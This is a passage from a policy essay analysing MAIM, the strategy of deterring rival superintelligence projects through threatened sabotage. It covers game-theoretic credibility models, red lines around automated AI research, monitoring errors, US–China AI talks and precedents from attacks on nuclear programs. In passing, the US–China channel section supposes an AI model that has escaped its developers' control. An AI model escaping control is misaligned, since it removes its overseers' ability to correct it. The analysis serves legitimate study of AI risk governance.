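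Delaney shows that the advice depends heavily on other judgments, so people who agree about how likely China is to attack can still disagree about whether to encourage an attack. Someone who thinks researchers are unlikely to make superintelligence safe without a long pause may accept some risk of war to get one, but someone who thinks a nuclear war would be worse than an unsafe race will not.

### How often must sabotage work?

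MAIM is mainly a threat of denial, so its effect depends on how likely the sabotage is to succeed. Suppose that winning the race would be worth *b* to a state, that its project costs *k* whether or not it succeeds, and that rivals successfully sabotage it with probability *d*. If the state gives up before starting, it gets 0. Racing pays as long as

(1 − *d*)*b* > *k*.

With *b* = 100 and *k* = 10, racing pays whenever *d* is below 0.9.

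The probability *d* is the threat's credibility multiplied by the chance that the sabotage would work. If sabotage would work 95 percent of the time, the target has to think the threat is about 95 percent likely to be real before it gives up (0.95 × 0.95 is roughly 0.9). If sabotage would work less than 90 percent of the time, the target should race even if it is certain that its rival will try. A threat of pure denial therefore has to be almost completely believed and almost certain to work, whereas a nuclear threat can deter even when the target thinks it is only a few percent likely to be carried out.

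The threshold falls if the attack also does other harm, for instance because the same data centers serve banks and hospitals, so that the threat combines denial with punishment. If the additional damage is 100, racing brings 100(1 − *d*) − 10 − 100*d*, which is positive only if *d* is below 0.45.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr have argued that halting an AI program is essentially as bad for a state as being attacked, since it loses the program either way. A state would then have little reason to halt. In the basic example they are nearly right. A state that halts at the start gets 0, and one that races and fails loses 10, which is small next to a prize of 100. Their objection also grows stronger as the project advances, because the state cannot recover what it has already spent. Once it has only 2 of the 10 left to spend, racing is worthwhile until *d* reaches 0.98.

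But the objection assumes that a state gets nothing by complying. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest tying the threat to especially risky methods such as recursion, so a state that complied could continue slower, safer work. Suppose this work is worth 60 after costs. Racing is worth 100(1 − *d*) − 10, which exceeds 60 only if *d* is below 0.3. This assumes that an attack would ruin the slower program too. If the state could return to that program after an attack, racing would still be better as long as *d* was below 0.75.

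| Situation of the target | Sabotage deters if its chance of success is above |
|---|---|
| Loses only the cost of the project | 90% |
| Has already spent four fifths of that cost | 98% |
| Would suffer further damage of 100 | 45% |
| Could do permitted work worth 60, which an attack would also ruin | 30% |
| Could do permitted work worth 60, before or after an attack | 75% |

A threat to sabotage only recursion is therefore much easier to make effective than a threat against all advanced AI, provided the target believes its rival won't sabotage the permitted work.

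Hendrycks and Khoja add that a determined state would have to spend heavily to protect its project, which would slow it down. The effect on deterrence depends on how much protection costs. Suppose protection cuts the success rate of sabotage from 95 to 70 percent. If it adds 10 to the cost of the project, the threshold falls only to 80 percent, which is still above the success rate, so no threat of sabotage will deter the state. If it adds 30, the threshold falls to 60 percent, and a threat will still deter the state if it thinks the threat is at least 86 percent likely to be real. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, both to discourage attacks and to keep its technology advancing.

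Sabotage may also only delay a project, since a state can rebuild its data centers. A delay might be enough if the prize comes from being far ahead, since a delay as long as the lead would erase it. Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was only about six months behind the United States in 2025. But a target with more computing power could pull ahead again, and the threatener would then have to repeat the attack.

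### Would the threatener go through with it?

The threatener has its own sum to do. Let *q* be the probability, in its leaders' judgment, that the rival's project would otherwise give the rival a decisive advantage, and *L* what they would lose if it did. Let *s* be the chance that sabotage works, *r* the risk that it leads to war, and *W* the loss from that war. Sabotage is worthwhile if

*sqL* > *rW*.

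Suppose *L* is 100, *q* is 0.5, *s* is 0.6, *r* is 0.05 and *W* is 500. The left side is then 30 and the right side is 25, so the threatener acts. But it would hold back if *s* fell to 0.4, *q* fell to 0.3, or *r* rose to 0.1. Critics of MAIM have given reasons to expect each of these changes.

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would succeed, because a cyberattack might not stop a project and developers might move their work elsewhere, spread it over many sites or put it underground. They argue that a state that lacks confidence in its sabotage cannot credibly threaten it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that AI projects are vulnerable now and that protecting them would take considerable time and effort and make them less competitive. Data centers are physically vulnerable. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* describes how Iranian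 drones damaged three Amazon facilities in the Middle East in March 2026. But neither side gives a success rate for sabotage, and damaging a building is much easier than stopping a national program.

Wildeford and Delaney also overstate how much confidence a threatener needs. In the example, the threatener attacks with a 60 percent chance of success. The target fully believes the threat but races anyway, because it gives up only if *d* reaches 90 percent. A threat of sabotage can therefore be believed and still be too weak to deter, and two states that both act sensibly can end up with an attack that neither wanted.

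The fear of retaliation is a more serious obstacle. Delaney thinks China might reasonably expect a fierce response to any physical attack on American soil, and that an attack on AI infrastructure could look more escalatory than the attacker intended because that infrastructure is so closely tied to economic and military power. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja don't reply to this directly, but argue that seeking total dominance through superintelligence is itself aggression, that sabotaging such a project would be self-defense, and that international norms will change as governments understand the danger. That might make other countries more forgiving, but it is less clear why it would calm a government that has just lost its most valuable data centers and does not think it was seeking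 dominance.

Leaders may also doubt that so much is at stake. Wildeford and Delaney note that a government would need to be very confident that a rival was about to dominate it before risking war, and AI might not turn out to be a winner-takes-all weapon. China might hope to copy or steal whatever the Americans built. Delaney reports that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy* imagines AI overcoming nuclear deterrence, but *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* points out that even a very capable AI would have no reliable way into systems physically cut off from outside networks.

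Hendrycks and Khoja answer that national security analysts in both countries already understand the argument, and that intelligence agencies and cyber commands routinely spy on rivals and prepare attacks. This is persuasive evidence for espionage and preparation, but weaker evidence for a missile strike, which a head of government would have to order. Analysts may believe in superintelligence for years before a president or party leader is willing to risk a war over it.

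The stakes could also be higher than in the example. If Chinese leaders thought that domination would be as bad as war, *L* would be 500, the left side would be 150, and they would accept a risk of war of up to 30 percent. Delaney notes that most states put their own survival first. Delaney and, separately, Hendrycks and Khoja single out Russia, which has little hope of keeping up in AI and so might have more reason than China to attack.

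### Telling a real threat from a bluff

A target can estimate how many missiles its rival has, but it can't observe *q* or *L*, which are private judgments of the rival's leaders. A government that privately put *q* at 0.1 would not carry out the threat in the example. It would still want the target to slow down, so it has reason to claim that it regards superintelligence as a mortal danger and will act on that belief.

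Denial leaves little room for such bluffs. If sabotage works 95 percent of the time and does no other damage, one bluff in every nineteen threats brings *d* down to 0.9. With more bluffs than that, racing is worthwhile against every threat. But if sabotage works 60 percent of the time and does further damage of 100, a quarter of threats can be bluffs.

Delaney thinks the United States might mistakenly dismiss a Chinese threat as a bluff, because China has followed many "final warnings" with little action. On Sartori's theory, a reputation for empty threats should make the next one less believable. But those warnings concerned other matters, and a government that did not act over a border incident might still act if it thought its survival was in danger. American officials discounted Chinese warnings in the autumn of 1950, and China then entered the Korean War.

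Delaney suggests that a state could show it was serious by escalating in steps, as do Hendrycks and Khoja. It would start with minor interference, and each further step would show a willingness to take the next. But a state risks little by taking the early steps. Hendrycks and Khoja say that intelligence agencies need hardly any excuse to spy on AI projects, and Delaney says that states already treat cyberattacks as normal. Even a state that would never fire a missile could therefore take these steps, so they would reveal little about whether it would go further.

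A cyberattack is stronger evidence of the attacker's resolve if it puts the attacker in some danger. A government that openly admitted disabling a rival's data center would be accepting a risk of retaliation that a less resolved government might avoid. This would be a threat that leaves something to chance, and the danger would make it work as a signal. A secret attack avoids much of that danger, so it signals less. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on knowing who was responsible. That is true of denial, because an anonymous attack can still wreck a project, but signaling does depend on it, because a target that can't identify the attacker can't learn how far that attacker would go.

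Reputation does less to make a sabotage threat believable than it did for the chain store's threat, because a threat to stop a rival from gaining permanent dominance may never come up again. If the threatener gives in, there may be no later dispute in which looking weak could hurt it, and the target has no record of similar threats from which to judge it. In the last town, the chain's threat wasn't believable because the chain had nothing to gain by fighting there. A saboteur that expects no later dispute still has a reason to act, because it wants to keep its rival from dominating it.

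The threat might be repeated. If sabotage only delays the project, the target will have to decide whether to rebuild, and it will remember the first attack. A state that expects several rounds could therefore gain by attacking early, even if the project is not very dangerous.

### A target that promises to retaliate

Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States could refuse to accept MAIM by protecting and concealing its AI projects and committing in advance to massive retaliation against anyone who attacked them. They cite the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review as a precedent for this threat. In it, the US government said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

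This counter-threat has the weakness that MAIM avoids, since retaliation would not bring back a destroyed data center. But retaliation would be so destructive that the threat could deter China even if China thought it unlikely to be carried out. In the earlier example, raising the risk of war from 5 to 10 percent was enough to stop the attack.

The counter-threat becomes more believable as the sabotage moves up the escalation ladder. Few people would expect a nuclear response to a hacked computer system, but they would more readily expect one if missiles landed in Virginia. Schelling's rule was that a country's threat to defend its own territory is believable even when unspoken. So the more likely a method is to stop a determined program, the less believable the threat to use it. Suppose the target thinks that a cyberattack is 90 percent likely to come and 40 percent likely to work, and that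 a missile strike is 30 percent likely to come and 90 percent likely to work. The chance of losing the project is then 36 percent from the cyberattack and 27 percent from the strike. Neither is near the 90 percent needed for pure denial, and the strike would fall short even of the 45 percent needed if it did the additional damage.

If one side bound itself to sabotage and the other to retaliate, they would be like the two parties in Kokotajlo's commitment race. Both threats would be completely credible, and the first project to cross the line would start a war. A threatener therefore gains from committing itself only if it commits first and its target notices.

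### Delaney's estimate

Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it will try to prevent that outcome with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. If it does, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Together, these estimates imply about a 25 percent chance that all three happen.

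Delaney says he treats the three claims as largely independent. His wording implies that each figure already takes the earlier claims as given. If so, multiplying the figures is correct whether or not the claims are independent. Independence matters only if he estimated each figure separately, and then the assumption is doubtful because, as he notes, China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate.

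An example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the American government is equally likely to be cautious or determined, and China can tell which. China attacks a cautious government 80 percent of the time and a determined one 40 percent of the time. A cautious government backs down 90 percent of the time and a determined one 30 percent. China's average chance of attacking is still 60 percent, and so is the American government's average chance of backing down, but the combined estimate becomes

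0.7 × (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3) ≈ 0.29.

If China instead attacked determined governments more often, because they frightened it more, swapping the 80 and 40 percent would give 21 percent. Dependence between the claims therefore changes the result only modestly, and less than uncertainty about the figures does. If all three figures were ten points lower, the result would be 15 percent, and if all three were ten points higher, it would be 39 percent.

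The definitions are a bigger problem than the multiplication. Delaney describes the 25 percent as the chance that these dynamics will slow AI development by at least six months. But his second claim, as he defines it, already includes such a delay, so by his figures the chance of one is 42 percent (0.7 × 0.6). The 25 percent is the chance that China delays the American project and the United States then gives way.

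Neither figure includes the case in which deterrence works best, where the United States believes the threat from the start and never races. China would then have no need to attack, and Delaney's second claim would be false. He mentions this possibility but doesn't give it a number. His 25 percent is therefore an estimate of how often sabotage would succeed after a threat had failed, and that rate could be low even if the threat were highly credible.

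### Planning to stop China

Discussions of MAIM usually imagine China sabotaging an American project. In *Superpowers and AGI*, published on August 27, 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, considers the possibility that the United States might want to stop a Chinese project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at a wide variety of tasks. The report's recommendations include a scenario exercise in which American officials would work out when and how they might act against such a project. It also recommends diplomatic channels with China, better tracking of progress toward AGI, and preparations to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first.

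Some press coverage went further. A TechRadar headline, *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* (Collins, 2026), attributes that advice to a former Obama administration official, the report's author Jacob Stokes. The Star's headline, *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026), is more accurate. Stokes does discuss strikes, but a French article, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, quotes him calling them the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war. He is less worried about computer sabotage. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes him as saying that cyberattacks on AGI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation".

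At an online event on September 3, Stokes went a little beyond the exercise. 华侨网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), an article on a Chinese-language news site, reports him as saying that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. The article quotes an American arms analyst, William Hartung, who called it extremely reckless to strike data centers because of how China might use them in the future. It acknowledges that a think tank's report is not a US government decision, but accuses the report's writers of poisoning the atmosphere.

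Stokes cannot commit the government to anything, so his report is not a deterrent threat. An exercise could make a later threat somewhat more believable by showing officials which measures were feasible, which would reduce doubts about capability. It would be weak evidence of resolve, because a government that would never attack could also hold one. Researchers at RAND already run similar exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes sessions in which participants face an imagined AI crisis, guided by a simulated national security adviser.

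Stokes also doubts the premise that would make an attack worthwhile. He argues that AGI would not automatically bring either country dominance, because the state that built it would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, and might fail. He adds that China's AI researchers do not focus on AGI in the way Silicon Valley does, although it is becoming a higher priority for Beijing. A president who agreed would have a low *q* and would find it hard to justify risking a war over an unfinished project.

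## Can a threat work if the forbidden step is hard to see and the weapon must stay secret?

A president who threatened a Chinese AI project would have to tell China which step, or "red line" as strategists call it, would bring an attack, and American intelligence would have to notice if China took that step. China would also have to believe that the United States could stop the project, which is hard to prove if the weapon is code that China could disable once it knew about it.

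### Unclear lines

Some red lines are easy to recognize. Schelling pointed out that "no gas" is a simple rule for two armies to keep, while "some gas" raises questions of how much, where and against whom. Other red lines are vague. In August 2012 Barack Obama said he would see the Syrian civil war differently if "a whole bunch of chemical weapons" were moved or used. By June 2013 his administration had concluded that Syrian forces had used the nerve agent sarin several times on a small scale, and it responded by promising the rebels more aid. That August, a much larger attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. Obama threatened air strikes, but called them off when Russia brokered a deal for Syria to give up its chemical weapons. Nobody outside the Syrian government knows whether it was deliberately testing him, but it had learned from the earlier attacks that small ones would not bring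 an American strike.

Whether a project's owner will test a vague line depends on how much the next step is worth. Suppose the project has 20 steps and the owner knows only that a rival will attack at one of them, each equally likely. The owner would lose 100 if attacked. The first step carries a 5 percent risk, or an expected loss of 5, so if each step is worth only 2, the owner never starts. If each is worth 10, the owner goes ahead. Every step that passes without an attack leaves fewer places where the line could be, so the next step is riskier, and after ten steps it is no longer worth taking. By then the owner has run a 50 percent chance of being attacked. If the owner had known where the line was, it would have stopped just short and avoided an attack.

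Small steps can also defeat a threatener that knows about each one. Schelling's example is a child told not to go in the water, who sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades, until his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. In the last section's example, the risk of war meant that sabotage left the threatener 25 worse off on average. If each of 20 steps leaves it 5 worse off, no single step is worth punishing, although together they leave it 100 worse off. To stop the series, the threatener has to treat its response to one step as a decision about all the rest, and the target has to believe that it will.

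### Mistaken alarms

Even a clear line deters only if the threatener can tell whether the target has crossed it. Let *h* be the probability of punishment after a crossing and *f* the probability of punishment without one. If crossing gains the target *b* and punishment costs it *c*, crossing raises its expected punishment from *fc* to *hc*. The target therefore does better to comply if

(*h* − *f*)*c* > *b*.

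This is Myerson's measure of deterrent value, with *f* now standing for punishment by mistake. Suppose *c* is 100 and *h* is 0.6. If the threatener never punishes an innocent target, the threat deters any crossing worth less than 60. If false alarms raise *f* to 0.3, it deters only crossings worth less than 30.

More resolve does not remove the errors. If a threatener's monitors catch 80 percent of crossings and raise a false alarm in 40 percent of innocent cases, and it acts on three quarters of its alarms, it has these values of *h* and *f* (0.6 and 0.3). Acting on every alarm would raise the difference between them from 0.3 to 0.4, but the threatener would then attack 40 percent of innocent targets instead of 30.

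The threatener can instead change how much evidence it requires before attacking. The next table illustrates this for a threatener that always attacks once it has that much evidence.

| Evidence required | Crossings punished (*h*) | Innocent projects punished (*f*) | *h* − *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near certainty | 20% | 1% | 0.19 |
| Strong evidence | 50% | 5% | 0.45 |
| Mere suspicion | 80% | 40% | 0.40 |
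| None | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Attacking on suspicion catches more violations than waiting for strong evidence, but it deters less because a target that complies is much more likely to be attacked anyway.

A government's threat to attack on mere suspicion is also harder to believe. Suppose 10 projects in 100 have crossed the line. A threatener that acts on suspicion gets 44 alarms, of which 8 (18 percent) are correct. If it waits for strong evidence, about 53 percent of its alarms are correct. In the last section's example, sabotage was worth the risk of war only if the threatener thought its rival had more than about a 42 percent chance of gaining a decisive advantage. Even if every crossing would bring such an advantage, suspicion would not justify sabotage and strong evidence would, and the target can work this out too.

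Successful deterrence makes alarms less reliable. If only 2 projects in 100 cross the forbidden line, an alarm based on strong evidence is right 17 percent of the time, and the threatener would do better to ignore it. But if the threatener ignores its alarms, crossing becomes safe again. As in poker, the outcome lies between these extremes, and with these numbers about 7 projects in 100 have to cross before an alarm is worth acting on.

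### A line around automated research

Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line for AI at an intelligence recursion, meaning AI research that is fully automated rather than merely assisted by AI.

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis argues that this red line comes too late. He says a red line is useful only if the target must cross it to do the dangerous thing, and if the threatener can monitor and explain it. A recursion might finish before a rival could identify it and respond. Even if the rival had time, waiting until automated researchers are at work leaves almost no margin for error.

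Abecassis also expects AI companies to approach the line in small steps without intending to, because the speedup that AI gives to researchers grows smoothly. A government can't easily draw the line a little earlier, around the ability to do such research, because a model trained to be better at programming will probably be better at AI research too. A ban on AI research ability would therefore also restrict programming ability. A foreign intelligence service has to judge a company's progress from outside, when even developers cannot predict how good their next model will be at a given task. A model's abilities can also grow after the main training run, when developers train it further or connect it to new tools.

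Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which would give rivals plenty of time. But a rival would spend some of that time detecting the recursion. If detection takes four months and deciding and preparing take one more, a six-month recursion leaves the rival one month to attack. A three-month recursion would end before the rival detected it, so *h* would be zero however resolved the rival was.

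Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centers. Outsiders can see these more easily, but he accepts that the world would have to wait for some of the benefits of advanced AI. An earlier line is also harder to enforce because it leaves states less to gain from complying. In the last section, a state that could do permitted work worth 60 gave up racing once sabotage was more than 30 percent likely to stop it. If an early line leaves it work worth only 20, that threshold rises to 70 percent. But mistaken attacks raise the threshold for the late line too. Suppose the permitted work costs 10, as the race does, and a complying state still faces a 30 percent chance of losing that work to sabotage. The state then gives up racing only if sabotage is more than 51 percent likely to stop it.

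So if a rival could, without ever making a mistake, stop 80 percent of projects that crossed the early line but only 40 percent of those that crossed the late one, only the early line would deter. With a smaller gap in visibility, the late line could be the better choice, because the target would have to give up less.

### Arnold's observability problem

Jason Ross Arnold, who wrote the observability critique for AI Frontiers, argues that watching chips and buildings may not be enough to track AI progress. Progress also depends on better algorithms, model architectures and uses of data, which satellite photographs can't show. His example is R1, the model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It needed much less computing infrastructure than leading American models, and it surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations.

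Poor indicators produce both false alarms and missed breakthroughs. Arnold imagines American analysts noticing that China is stockpiling advanced chips and concluding that it is about to pull ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud computing service. The United States would then attack an innocent project. The analysts might also miss a powerful new architecture, in which case the United States would do nothing while China won.

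The work is also spread over many laboratories, some with several sites. Arnold expects China to find it easier to spy on American laboratories than the United States does to spy on Chinese ones, because American companies have lax security and China's government can watch its own citizens more freely, although Chinese companies do publish many of their models. The two countries would then have different values of *h* and *f*, so China's threat might deter where an identical American one did not. A state can also spread false information to make its project look less advanced. The spying needed to monitor a rival is hard to distinguish from spying to steal its technology.

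Arnold worries most about how uncertainty affects a frightened government. If it thinks its rival is near a breakthrough and waits for better intelligence, it may be too late to act. Its rival knows this and may attack first to protect itself.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not anyone adopted MAIM. They are right that a government could panic even without MAIM. But MAIM relies on states attacking, or threatening to attack, based on what they observe, so their reply doesn't solve the problem of a low *h* or a high *f*.

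### Which ambiguity can deter?

Hendrycks and Khoja also reply that deterrence does not need precise red lines. The United States threatens a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without specifying how destructive, yet no rival has tested that threshold by shutting down the American power grid. Laws that require "reasonable" conduct also influence people without telling them exactly what is allowed. They add that tax law, which mostly avoids such terms, is unusually fragile.

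In both examples, the uncertainty is about where the line is or how severe the response will be, not about whether somebody did the thing in question. A national blackout is visible to everyone, and the state that caused it knows that it did. A court deciding whether a driver was reasonable first hears evidence of what the driver did. But a threatener may never learn that an automated research program exists. Vagueness about the line can make a cautious target keep its distance, as the owner of the 20-step project did when each step was worth only 2. When the threatener doesn't know what the target is doing, however, *h* is lower or *f* is higher, so the target has less reason to keep any distance at all.

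The power grid is also weak evidence that ambiguity deterred attacks, because a state at peace with the United States may not have wanted to cause a blackout there. Superintelligence is much more tempting, and a vague line works worst when the target is strongly tempted to cross it.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a threat can be too vague, since a rival threatened with attack over something as ill-defined as "AGI" would not know what to avoid. They expect governments to clarify their lines through continuing talks. If talks fail, minor sabotage would show the target that it had gone too far.

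### Weapons that work only if they stay secret

A state can parade a missile without making it less useful, but a cyberweapon usually depends on a flaw in the target's systems that the target can fix once it knows about it. In *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (2017), Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay describe how this need for secrecy can undermine nuclear deterrence. Deterrence works because each side knows what the other can do, while a cyberattack on a rival's nuclear command system works only if the rival does not expect it. A state that has secretly gained the power to disable its rival's missiles becomes bolder in a crisis. The rival, unaware of this, stands as firm as before, so war becomes more likely.

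A secret ability to wreck an AI project creates the same problem. Suppose a saboteur has found a flaw that gives it an 80 percent chance of stopping the project. If it describes the flaw, the target repairs it and the chance falls to 10 percent. If it keeps quiet, the target guesses that sabotage has a 20 percent chance of working. If permitted work is worth 60 and the saboteur never attacks by mistake, the target gives up racing only when it thinks that chance is above 30 percent, so it races in either case. The flaw is serious enough to deter the target, but the saboteur has no way to use it as a deterrent. If the saboteur keeps the flaw secret, it will probably end up carrying out the sabotage.

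A state could say that it can stop the project but refuse to explain how. But a state that couldn't stop it could say the same thing and give the same excuse for not proving it. In *The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace* (2017), Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan pointed out that an attack on a particular system takes long preparation and secret access, and that a threat specific enough to be convincing tells the defenders where to look. They thought cyber operations could help wear an opponent down or make its plans fail, but were poorly suited to threats of punishment.

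States still reveal some secret capabilities. In *Conceal or Reveal?* (*International Security*, winter 2019–20), Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long argue that the choice depends on how much military advantage a state would lose by revealing a capability. It loses little if it has other ways of doing the same job, or if its rival could not counter the capability even after learning of it. It loses most if the capability is unique and easy to counter, as Canopy Wing was. This American program of the 1980s aimed to disrupt Soviet military communications in a nuclear war. After an American soldier sold the program's documents to East German intelligence, the Eastern bloc could start work on countermeasures.

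This favors hiding a flaw in the software that runs an AI data center if the state knows of only one. A state with ten such flaws could use up one as a demonstration, though the target might then search for the others. A state need not hide that it can hit a large building with a missile, since the owner cannot move the building. Nor need it hide that it can cut off the supply of vital components, since new factories take years to build.

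The abilities a state can safely show, such as missile strikes, are often the ones it seems least willing to use. Adding them to a threat therefore does little to reduce doubts about the malicious code it would use more readily.

### Sabotage without a signature

An anonymous attack can stop a rival's project, but it is a poor way to tell the rival that it has crossed a line. For Hendrycks and Khoja, the purpose of early sabotage is to send that message.

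The target may not realize that it was attacked. Suppose that in a given year an AI project has a 10 percent chance of a serious accidental failure, and that a rival sabotages it with the same probability in a way that looks accidental. If the project fails, the developer can conclude only that sabotage and bad luck are about equally likely. Even if it finds malicious code, it may not know whether China, Russia or a criminal group planted it, or whether the attacker objected to automated research or to the whole project. If the developer doesn't know what the attacker objected to, it cannot tell what it would have to stop doing.

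A saboteur could admit responsibility in private and let both governments deny it in public. Austin Carson and Keren Yarhi-Milo argued in *Covert Communication* (2017) that states do send messages through covert operations and that rivals often understand them, partly because such operations use up resources and carry risks. This is evidence against the view that only public acts signal resolve. The argument applies better to smuggled weapons, which intelligence services can trace, than to corrupted training data. A state could also falsely claim credit for an accident, so a real saboteur would have to prove its claim with details that only it could know, and these may expose the method.

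War games offer some hint of what happens when sabotage becomes routine. Abecassis reports that in two series of tabletop exercises, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, and both sides slowed down but carried on. Even missile strikes did not stop AI development in the games he had seen. He admits that the sample is small. Players may also accept the loss of an imaginary data center more easily than a government would accept the loss of a real one.

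### Inspecting computing facilities

Verification could both raise *h* and lower *f*. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest checking where chips are and using AI to help inspect data centers, and they describe the early research as promising. Counting and locating chips would show how much computing power a country has, but not how it uses that power. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed that chips occasionally record the state of the neural network they are training, and that inspectors later check a sample of these records against the training runs the developer declared. This method is better suited to catching a large secret training run than to showing whether people or machines are directing the research.

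Inspection would also make a weapon's secrecy less important. If both sides could see a breach, they could respond openly, for example by cutting off chip supplies, and would not need a hidden flaw.

It is difficult to get a rival to agree to inspections. MIRI criticizes *Superintelligence Strategy* for claiming that the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand them. If a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat, it cannot use that threat to obtain them. Abecassis sees one way out, which is to threaten something else, such as AI projects that are not dangerous or assets unrelated to AI. He notes that this would amount to blackmail, that states would resist it, and that they would have reason to distrust any information it produced. The problem may be less serious than he suggests, since a state that can see large data centers, but not what happens inside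 them, could threaten to sabotage them if its rival refuses to admit inspectors. A refusal would be a clear and visible line, but the state would still be threatening to attack a project that might be innocent.

Inspectors also learn where a facility is weak. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that states often reject agreements that would benefit both sides because monitoring thorough enough to catch cheating exposes too much to a possible attacker. MAIM's supporters want projects to stay vulnerable, so they may not see this as a drawback, but the government that has to admit the inspectors will.

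### The US–China channel

Washington and Beijing have begun to talk about AI, but not about inspections or sabotage. They held their first AI dialogue just before a September 2026 summit in Washington, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit produced no formal AI agreement. But the governments then announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due by November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which differ mainly in terminology. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

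A channel like this could prevent some mistaken attacks. A government that noticed a surge in a rival's computing could ask about it before acting, and a government whose model had escaped control could say so before anyone mistook the result for a cyberattack. Both sides want to avoid a war over an accident, so they have some reason to believe each other about accidents. They have much less reason to believe each other about a suspected breach, because a state that was secretly automating its research would give the same innocent explanation as one that wasn't.

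That autumn, 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed what the November talks still had to settle. The two sides needed shared definitions of a major risk and a serious loss of control, and rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what would follow if a country failed to report one. Shared definitions would also help in drawing a red line. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said on November 11 that he hoped to build the warning channel with China and exchange standards for testing models, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). Six days later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reported that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

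Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen. According to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China's account had a single line on AI, which called for closer coordination and for keeping AI "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

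Thorbecke sees more movement outside the summits. China's AI safety framework of September 2026 lists loss of control among its risks, and Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, has said that self-improving AI systems will require international cooperation. Such self-improvement is close to what Hendrycks and Khoja want to forbid, so the two countries may find it easier to agree on what to monitor than on how to respond. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in December, according to *Summarizing Shenzhen* (2026), from the National Committee on United States–China Relations.

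## What do past attacks on nuclear programs and data centers show?

No government has openly attacked a rival's AI project to slow it down. The closest precedents involve nuclear programs, which states have bombed, sabotaged and threatened since the Second World War. The attacker usually wanted to stop a rival from finishing its program, as an attacker would under MAIM, rather than punish it afterward.

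### Attacks made and attacks dropped

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) examines cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. Such cases were more likely if the two states had fought each other before, if their foreign policy interests diverged, and if the state with the program was highly authoritarian.

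Most attacks on nuclear programs came during wars already under way. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) reports only two peacetime attacks up to 2012, both by Israel. Wartime attacks often achieved little. In 1942, British commandos failed to destroy a Norwegian plant that supplied Germany with heavy water, and in 1943 Allied bombers set back the plant's production by only a few months. In the 1991 Gulf War, many American bombs missed Iraq's nuclear sites, and the United States did not attack some sites because it did not know about them.

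States have also dropped many plans to attack. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen attacks on states without nuclear weapons since 1941. He also describes at least seven pairs of states in which one seriously considered such an attack on the other but held back. The true number of abandoned plans is probably higher, since governments seldom publish them. The reasons for holding back varied, as four of the cases show.

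| Attack considered | Why it did not happen |
|---|---|
| United States on China, 1963–64 | Risk of war, doubtful benefits and no Soviet support |
| Soviet Union on South Africa, 1970s | Moscow asked Washington for help and did not get it |
| India on Pakistan, 1982–87 | Indian officials feared international condemnation, among other things |
| United States on North Korea, 1994 | High military costs, then a diplomatic bargain |

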